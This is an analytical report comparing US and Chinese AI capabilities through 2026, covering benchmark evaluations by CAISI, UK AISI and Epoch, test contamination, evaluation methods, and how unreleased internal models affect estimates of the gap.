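UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) applies the matching method only to hacking, comparing two open-weight Chinese models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

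The institute also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The institute's range of four to seven months for the gap comes from both kinds of test. It had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

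The institute considers the network attacks weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. It also warns that past lags don't show how soon open-weight models will repeat the sharp improvement in hacking that closed models made in April 2026.

### Which models the estimates count

Nearly all these reports use the word "frontier", but they apply it to different models. CAISI's May chart compares the "most capable publicly released" models of the two countries, so its eight-month figure measures the public gap.

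The July report is slightly less clear. It draws the trend line through models that beat every earlier release from the same country, but its results also include Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the American models' abilities with some of the companies' safeguards switched off, so the GPT-5.5 it tested was not in a form that ordinary customers could buy.

An estimate can also miss models that are already on sale. For its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, CAISI tested three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model, but none from Google or xAI. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, nevertheless refers to the "best U.S. model." The evaluation found that the best American model tested solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best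 DeepSeek model, but it did not give a lag in months.

Comparisons of open and closed models are only a rough substitute for comparisons of China and the United States. Alibaba, for example, sold Qwen3-Max only through an API, so a study of open models would leave it out. Meta's Llama models are American but open-weight, so counting them can make open models look closer to the frontier than Chinese models were.

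The measured gap also depends on whether an analyst counts from a model's announcement or its release. According to Epoch, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3 by December 2025. Epoch counts from o3's release, eight months earlier. Counting from its announcement would add four months to the lag, even with the same scores.

In discussing their method, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch note that the true gap may be larger than their estimate because of unreleased models. This supports the premise of the measurement claim, but they don't estimate how large the correction should be.

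### Why percentages and months can disagree

In April 2026, just before CAISI put China about eight months behind, the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely." The annual index, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, is a standard reference for policymakers. The gap was 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026). This was the lead Anthropic's best model held in March, and DeepSeek's R1 had briefly matched the top American system in February 2025 (Business Today, 2026).

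Both results could be right, because a percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. V4 is 460 points below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, which is 37% of GPT-5.5's score. On Epoch's index, the same two models are 9.4 points apart, or 6%. CAISI's formula uses only differences in points, so adding 5,000 points to every model and every task would shrink the 37% gap to 7% without changing the formula's predictions.

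The percentage of tasks solved has a natural zero but also a ceiling. On the three mathematics tests in CAISI's May report, V4 scored between 96% and 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. Once nearly every new model gets nearly everything right, the gap on such tests will be small, however many months separate the models.

The faster AI progresses, the less time a given gap in points represents. Epoch found that the frontier advanced by about 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by about 14 points a year after they arrived. A 7-point gap equals 14 months of progress at the earlier rate and six months at the later one.

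The gap has shrunk in months but grown in points. In May 2024 a Chinese model surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4 for the first time, 14 months after GPT-4's release. American progress had been slow in between, and the best American model that month was less than 3 points better than GPT-4. V4 matched a model that was only eight and a half months old, but by then GPT-5.5 was more than 9 points ahead of V4. China's lag in months had fallen by more than a third, while the difference in capability had more than tripled. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Chinese models are fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now," meaning that more progress happens in each month.

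A lag in months helps estimate how soon China will have an ability that American models have today. To judge how much more an American model can do now, an analyst needs the difference in points or, better, results on the specific tasks that matter. A percentage from an unspecified index is little use for either.

### The published estimates

By the autumn of 2026, estimates of the gap differed more than ever. Kimi K3 had cast doubt on the old consensus of six to 12 months, reported in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Some estimates published soon after its release were much lower. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought the gap had shrunk to a couple of weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, while Mowshowitz's median guess was six months.

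In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). The figures came from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put China two to three months behind and thought the gap had been two to three years before DeepSeek emerged. That earlier estimate is well above the 14-month maximum that Epoch has measured since 2023.

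American estimates that autumn were higher. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, spoke of a lead of about six months at a Harvard forum (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). In late November, Ahmed warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

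| Source and date | Models counted | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models; four from OpenAI and Anthropic | Best US model solves over 20% more software and hacking tasks | 19 benchmarks |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking; GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on multi-step hacking and software tasks | Eight benchmarks |
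| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best released models of each country with enough public scores | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 | Daily comparison on one index |
| Stanford HAI, April 2026 | Top model of each country | 2.7% | Performance score |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro; publicly released US models | About 8 months | Item response model, five fields |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, any country | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | Daily comparison on Epoch's index |
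| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2; leading US models | About 6 months (matches GPT-5.2) | Item response model, four fields |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro; closed models | 4 to 7 months; 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | Hacking tests only |
| The Harvard Crimson, October 2026 | "Frontier" development, models not specified | About 6 months | Sullivan's judgement |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Top models of each country | About 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence |
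| China Daily, October 2026 | Large models in general | 2 to 3 months | Zhang's judgement |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months | News analysis |

Some of this disagreement disappears when the estimates measure the same abilities. CAISI and UK AISI used largely different hacking tests on GLM-5.2, and both found that it performed like Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI's estimate of a longer lag for the same model, about six months, covers its abilities as a whole.

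The tested estimates for 2026 still range from four to eight months, depending on the subject and how catching up is defined. That four-month spread is as long as OpenAI's delay in releasing o3. An agency that knew exactly what American laboratories were holding back could correct the public gap for a delay of that size, but the gap is uncertain by about as much. The agency would first have to decide which models, abilities and starting date to use.

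## How public benchmarks distort the comparison

Test scores can mislead an agency even after it has settled those choices. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of V4 Pro's progress differed by six months because DeepSeek's tests put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI's put it level with the older GPT-5. Both compared V4 Pro with models that customers could already use, so unreleased models don't explain the difference.

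CAISI's scores for V4 and three American models show where the disagreement comes from. CAISI included GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller, cheaper OpenAI model, to compare costs.

| Field | Test | Questions | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
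| Software | PortBench | Private | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Mostly private | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
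| All fields | CAISI's capability score | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

CAISI built PortBench as a held-out benchmark, keeping the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. ARC-AGI-2 is nearly held-out, though a few outside parties may have seen the questions CAISI used.

### Who picks the tests

A developer announcing a model chooses which test results to publish. It can leave out the tests the model does badly on, so the published results can give a wrong overall impression even if every number is accurate. American companies also choose which results to publish, so the bias favours whoever is making the announcement.

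DeepSeek's technical report on V4 left out CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and the private ARC-AGI-2 questions, three tests on which V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests and lost the other by one point, so an analyst who looked only at those five would agree with DeepSeek.

CAISI avoided this bias by committing to its tests in advance. But its chart comparing DeepSeek's tests with its own includes only the CAISI tests on which V4 fell behind, so the contrast looks starker than it does in the full table. The eight-month estimate doesn't have this problem because CAISI calculated it from the whole suite.

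Moonshot's list of 35 tests for Kimi K3 was lopsided in a different way. scaling01 counted 12 tests of vision and 12 of agentic work, in which a model uses tools to complete a multi-step job. The list had no tests of hacking, biology, chemistry or long documents, and little serious mathematics. A reader could fairly conclude that Kimi K3 wrote code about as well as the leading American models, but not that it matched them overall.

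Independent rankings also depend on which tests their makers choose. An index from the company Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind on it. On Epoch's index, the same model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in the same week.

The news item *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) shows how a strong result in one subject can influence a national comparison. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. But in CAISI's tests on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

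### Leaked questions and training for the test

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can happen unintentionally. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether models can fix about 500 real bugs from 12 open-source projects. The projects have published the fixes, and laboratories train their models on public code, so a model's training data may include the fix for a bug it appears to solve.

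V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench, which asks models to rewrite a program in another programming language. It is doubtful that this difference shows V4 had seen the public answers, because American models had similar results. GPT-5.4 mini got 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, almost exactly V4's pattern. Opus 4.6 was 2 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 18 behind on the private one. In CAISI's July results, Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench. Much of the difference between the two tests therefore seems to come from the different skills they require, not from anything particular to Chinese models.

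American models are contaminated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns of conversation to try to draw out the answer. All three models recalled the original fix or the exact wording of at least some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. The audit did not include any Chinese models, so it cannot show whether contamination inflates American or Chinese scores more.

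OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59% of them, such as a hidden check for a function name not given in the problem. If those 82 or so problems are nearly impossible for a model that has not seen the answers, such a model should score at most about 84%. CAISI measured 90% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model may have remembered some answers or earned credit for partial fixes, because CAISI counts the individual checks that a fix passes.

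To correct for contamination, an analyst would need to know what was in each model's training data. OpenAI has that information for GPT-5.5. Inside knowledge of American laboratories would therefore improve the comparison here, but it would be knowledge about models already on sale.

A laboratory can also keep a benchmark's questions out of its training data but train heavily on similar ones, which AI researchers call "benchmaxxing." Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected it in Kimi K3, which scored well on benchmarks but seemed somewhat brittle on other work. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to appear close behind. But he considers their models "genuinely strong" and thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone.

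*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that public tests understate the trailing side's lag. It compares open-weight and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Ihle sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5%, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. By May 2026, the lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gave nearly the same results from mid-2024 onwards.

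The private figure may be somewhat too high. The private tests cover different subjects from the public ones and include all three of the study's reasoning benchmarks. Developers of closed models may also be able to see the private questions, because an evaluator usually has to send them to a server that the developer or its cloud partner controls. An open-weight model can run on the evaluator's own machines without its developer seeing the questions. An appendix to *How far behind are open models?* warns that this difference could inflate American scores on ARC-AGI-2. It also notes that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, another of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems.

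CAISI's procedure has the same asymmetry. It accesses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services but runs Chinese models on servers it controls. The American companies have therefore had an opportunity to train on PortBench questions, and DeepSeek has not, though there is no public evidence that any American company has done so.

### Tests that have become too easy

On all three mathematics tests, V4 and GPT-5.5 score too close to the maximum for the results to separate them, a problem known as saturation. On OTIS-AIME 2025, GPT-5.5 leads by one problem out of 30. The results would look much the same whether V4 were as good at mathematics as GPT-5.5 or far worse.

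A harder test can reveal the difference. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of problems meant to challenge expert mathematicians. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a newer and stronger model than V4, scored about 39% on it, while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

CAISI's capability formula reduces the distortion from saturated tests. How much information a task provides about a model's ability depends on p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. The product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.03 when p is 97%, so a question that V4 nearly always gets right provides about a ninth as much information as one it gets right half the time. The overall score therefore depends mostly on fields where the tests aren't saturated. A plain average of percentages doesn't make this adjustment, so each saturated test makes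 the gap look smaller.

Tests can lose their value quickly, so evaluators have to keep replacing them. In December 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 still scored 34 points apart on the hacking test Cybench. By July 2026, according to preliminary results that Mowshowitz collected, both Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K3 had saturated it.

### Prompts, budgets and hosting

The distortions described so far mostly make Chinese models look closer than they are. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, often makes them look further behind. A tester in Washington or London may not know the best settings for a model from Beijing, and so may conclude that it lacks abilities it has.

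When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence in that answer. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower, so a tester who left it out would have reported a gap in mathematics where there was almost none. UK AISI acknowledges that its hacking tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to optimise its setup for them.

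Scores also depend on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a model can use. CAISI limits the number for each task, so a model that needs to think at length may run out before it finishes. The software vendor Kimchi lists V4 at 80.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with CAISI's 74%. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, its token limits and the software it puts around the model.

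Low scores do not distort the comparison if every model loses about the same amount. A commenter on Ihle's post pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were also about six points below the official ones. Part of that difference comes from how CAISI averages the results, but the similar gaps are some evidence that CAISI's methods do not penalise only Chinese models.

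Developers can use generous settings for their own models. Moonshot ran all its published tests of Kimi K3 at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than comparable tests of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mowshowitz. A customer who pays per token may never see that performance.

A model's score can also depend on who hosts it. Outside companies that host open-weight models sometimes introduce bugs that make the models slightly worse, and Ihle warns that this may inflate the gap on private tests. CAISI avoided this problem with V4 and GLM-5.2 by hosting them itself, and it checked its setup by reproducing some of the developers' own results.

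Elicitation errors are probably too small to explain the six-month disagreement over V4. Suppose a bad test setup cut a model's chance of success on a typical task from 50% to 45%. The model would lose about 35 points on CAISI's scale, or about 70 if its chance fell to 40%. The American frontier rose by roughly 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so these errors would add about three to six weeks to the measured lag. A similar mistake does more harm at high success rates, where a drop from 97% to 90% more than triples the number of failures.

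### Kimi K3 in July 2026

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, it conceded that the model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Much of the press coverage made stronger claims. Kimi K3 had become the first Chinese model to lead Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which produces the part of a website or app that users see. Arena asks people to compare the work of different models and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 scored 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for Sol. On Arena's Elo-style scale, the lead over Fable 5 means that voters would prefer Kimi K3's work about 57% of the time.

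Axios said China had erased America's lead, citing this result and Kimi K3's place above Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking. Fortune (2026) called Kimi K3 a "Mythos-level model" that had arrived months ahead of schedule. It said the news might lead Washington to loosen its controls on American labs, or encourage officials who wanted to hold back China's AI industry. Google's shares fell 4.4% that day, and Nvidia's fell more than 2%. Mowshowitz objected that Axios had treated a single ranking service as proof, and worried that similar reasoning had influenced Washington policy before.

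Other early results were much more mixed. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. It was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath. A preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index put Kimi K3 exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. Its overall ability was about what an analyst would have predicted, but it was surprisingly uneven across tasks.

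On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of hacking, a skill that none of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks measured. The first part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, a model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker wants.

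Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In CAISI's report earlier that month, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. GLM-5.2's score differed by about three points between the two reports, so comparisons between them are only rough.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI had used for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven out of ten. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success shows only that a model can attack small, badly protected networks once it has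 a way in.

These results contradicted the headlines about who leads. They were less reassuring about safety, because Moonshot was about to publish the weights and Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting any of the attacks. Someone defending a small company's network has reason to worry about a model that succeeds one time in ten, even if American models succeed more often.

The joint assessment did not state the lag in months. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, interpreted it as putting Kimi K3 closer to six months behind in hacking, in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The evidence was thin because Kimi K3's hosting arrangements had limited the institutes to a few tests. Private tests by others gave conflicting results. Mowshowitz quotes one that put Kimi K3 about level with GPT-5.5 at hacking, and a security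 researcher who found it worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most tasks. Training on the outputs of American models that refuse to hack may explain some of the weakness.

A model that does better on some benchmarks than others can look stronger or weaker than it is, depending on which results come out first. If the first headlines about Kimi K3 had reported its FrontierMath score, reporters could have described it as seven months behind.

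### Objections to CAISI's method

Outsiders cannot check CAISI's private tests. This weakens the case against DeepSeek's figures, because ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench account for the two largest gaps between V4 and Opus 4.6. In May, CAISI said it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench, but its July report gave it only a short paragraph. Outsiders also cannot fully repeat the hacking tests on American models, because CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off.

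The best reply is that other testers have found similar lags with their own methods. Epoch AI's index, which relies on different tests, also matched V4 with GPT-5. An October 2026 entry on Epoch's *Open-weight models* page puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. In 2025 the independent evaluator METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work on their own about as well as leading models from late 2024. These findings make an eight-month lag more believable than a two-month one, though they don't prove that PortBench is a good test.

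CAISI also chose to give its five fields equal weight. The difference between the scores of GPT-5.5 and V4 is 39 points in hacking, 33 in abstract reasoning, about 20 in software, between 5 and 6 in science and 2 in mathematics. Those differences average 20 points. The average would be less than 4 for science and mathematics alone, and 36 for hacking and abstract reasoning alone. CAISI's formula is more complicated than an average, but its result also depends on the choice of weights.

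Equal weights are easy to understand, and CAISI cannot adjust them after seeing a result it dislikes, but they are not neutral, because someone has to decide what counts as a field. CAISI treats mathematics and science as two fields and has no field for vision, although vision tests made up a third of Moonshot's tests. An official worried about attacks on power stations would reasonably give hacking more than a fifth of the weight.

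Another objection is that no single number can describe what a model can do. Lambert complains in Interconnects that a combined score squeezes too many weaknesses and margins of error into one metric. CAISI's formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Epoch's method instead estimates how quickly scores on each benchmark rise as models improve. CAISI says it prefers its own formula because it is simple and predicts results well.

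CAISI does publish the individual test results and, in its July report, a separate score for hacking. That addresses the objection for readers of the whole report, but not for a policymaker who hears only that China is eight months behind.

Finally, CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments. After the Kimi K3 test, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, cited the results as evidence that the United States still led. Political pressure could push the estimate either way. An official defending export controls might want a large gap to show that they work, while one asking Congress for money might prefer a small one.

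Some of CAISI's findings are awkward for American companies. It reported that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Britain's participation in the Kimi K3 test adds a second evaluator, although Britain is a close American ally. The strongest safeguard is that DeepSeek and Z.ai have published their weights, so anyone who doubts CAISI, including the Chinese developers, can run those models on the seven public tests and compare the scores.

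### Models that testers cannot obtain

Better tests do not help when the tester cannot get access to a model. The day after Kimi K3's release, the risk-analysis company RANE (2026) noted that the rankings placing K3 near the top left out Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Epoch's index has a similar limit because, as *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* explains, Epoch can score only models with enough public benchmark results.

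CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, and its ExploitBench results suggest how much leaving out one model can change a comparison. Kimi K3 scored 32%, about 9 points below GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, and about 25 points below Mythos Preview. An analyst without the Mythos result would have seen a gap a little over a third as large. Models that Anthropic, OpenAI or Moonshot had not shared with any tester had no independent scores.

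## How unreleased models change the estimated gap

Correcting the public gap for models that no outsider has scored requires knowing how long American and Chinese laboratories each hold their models back. Since 2025, American companies have revealed a fair amount about their delays, but far less is public about delays in China. The correction can lengthen or shorten the estimated gap, depending on which country's laboratories wait longer.

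### How long American laboratories hold models back

A release delay starts when a model first works inside the laboratory. Companies seldom announce that date or the start of internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. An analyst usually has to count from something later, such as the first published result from the model, so most figures for the delay are minimums. For example, the four months between OpenAI's announcement of o3 and its release leave out the time OpenAI spent using o3 before announcing it.

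In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. OpenAI released GPT-5, a different model, on August 7, and in late August Delaney and Acharya wrote that the olympiad model was still months from release. So OpenAI apparently already had a model that was better at mathematics than GPT-5 when GPT-5 went on sale. This matters for estimates of China's lag because CAISI and Epoch AI both matched DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.

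Anthropic, by contrast, held back Mythos Preview because it believed the model was too dangerous for general release. In April 2026 it gave access to only about 50 organisations, according to AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. In Anthropic's tests, the model built a working attack on the Firefox browser 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the company's previous model. Of its next models, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release but restricted access to Mythos 5, which has advanced hacking abilities, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*.

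By August 2026 OpenAI had a similar problem. It could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level of danger in the company's safety policy, so it slowed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It still released a version by late November.

Anthropic had a model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. It considered Model 2 a noticeable improvement, but a smaller step than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

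The public's best evidence about internal models that autumn came from mathematics. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since the nineteenth century. OpenAI used an internal model to help prove hundreds of other results.

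Published proofs like these reveal abilities that no customer can buy. But they are a poor guide to the release delay in months, because a laboratory can also use far more computing power on a problem than a customer would, which may partly explain the proofs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

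Mills's November 24 article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Stix and colleagues had predicted in April 2025 that companies might use some of their best systems only internally, but expected competition to be the main motive.

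Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had paused model launches until its filters against misuse improve (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The pause therefore has no fixed end date. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

During a release pause, staff can keep using and improving the models they have, so the domestic frontier moves further ahead of the public one. A training delay instead slows the domestic frontier itself, which reduces the American lead, though perhaps not by much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

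In early December Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published charts of the company's models since 2023. They included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had on general release.

| Model | Already working by | Later status | Release delay |
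|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | December 2024 | Released in April 2025 | At least 4 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | Months from release in late August 2025 | Probably several months |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Still restricted in mid-July 2026 | About 3 months or more |
| Anthropic's August internal model | August 2026 | Unreleased in early December 2026 | More than 3 months |

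The table is biased towards long delays. A model that goes on sale a few weeks after training rarely makes news as an unreleased model, so nobody records its delay. The evidence shows that American laboratories sometimes wait three months or more, but not how long they wait on average.

### What is known about Chinese delays

No Chinese laboratory is known to have published a chart like Kaplan's. Estimates of Chinese delays therefore depend mostly on the laboratories' incentives, along with a few indirect signs.

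There are good reasons to expect Chinese developers to release models soon after finishing them. The leading developers want to appear close behind the American frontier, and to show it they need models that people can try. Z.ai also has shareholders to consider, so it has little to gain from withholding a strong model. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, and by July its market value had risen about tenfold to $65 billion, according to CAISI.

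Chinese developers have also had less reason to delay releases on safety grounds, because their models have been worse at hacking than the best American ones. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking by outsiders. It may have run such tests privately, but if it skipped them, it saved some of the time American companies spend on them before a release.

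But some Chinese release delays could be long. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. It is unclear how much time this adds for a new version of a product the authorities already know. A company short of advanced chips may also have to wait until it can serve a new model to millions of users. The motive that Delaney and Acharya describe, keeping a model that speeds up research away from competitors, applies to Chinese companies as well as American ones. A Chinese laboratory that feared tighter American export controls might have another reason to hide its best work.

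A closed model can still be a released one. Alibaba, for example, sold access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights. CAISI tested Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, which it could not do with a closed model. If the best Chinese model on the market were closed, an evaluator that relied on downloads would put China further behind than it was.

### From the public gap to the internal gap

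Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a model on date C, and an American laboratory released an equally capable model on an earlier date A. The public gap is C − A. If the Chinese model had already worked inside its laboratory for c months and the American one for a months, the two laboratories reached that capability on dates C − c and A − a. The internal gap is the time between those two dates:

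(C − c) − (A − a) = (C − A) + a − c

In words:

internal gap = public gap + American release delay − Chinese release delay

CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4, a public gap of about eight months, can serve as an example. The delays in this table are invented.

| Public gap | American delay | Chinese delay | Internal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 months | 1 month | 11 months |
| 8 months | 2 months | 5 months | 5 months |
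| 8 months | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |

In the top row, released models understate the American lead by three months. In the middle row, they overstate it by three months. In the bottom row, the delays are equal and cancel out, so the public gap is correct even though both countries have better models than they have released. So the prediction that agencies with only public information will keep understating the American lead holds only if American laboratories usually wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models. The reasons for expecting short Chinese delays make this plausible, but nobody outside China has the dates to prove it.

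An agency that learns the American delay knows one of the two delays it needs to estimate the internal gap. Suppose it first believes that each country's delay could be anywhere from one to five months. With a public gap of eight months, the internal gap could be as short as four months (8 + 1 − 5) or as long as 12 (8 + 5 − 1). If the agency then learns that the American delay is exactly four months, the range narrows to between seven and 11 months, half its original width.

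The agency's typical error would shrink by less than that. The two delays are unlikely to be at opposite extremes, so the largest errors were already rare. If the delays are equally uncertain and unrelated, removing the uncertainty about one of them reduces the typical error by only about 30%.

Knowing the American delay lets the agency set an upper limit on the internal gap. A Chinese laboratory cannot release a model before it has one, so the Chinese delay is never less than zero. If the public gap is eight months and the American delay is four, the internal gap is at most 12 months. The agency cannot set a lower limit this way, because the Chinese laboratory might have had its model for a long time before releasing it.

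The olympiad model is a rough example. In late November 2025, about four months after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which it said had also reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems. The internal gap in that kind of mathematics was therefore at most about four months plus however long OpenAI had its result before announcing it. An analyst who compared only released models would have missed OpenAI's result and might have put DeepSeek level with OpenAI or ahead of it.

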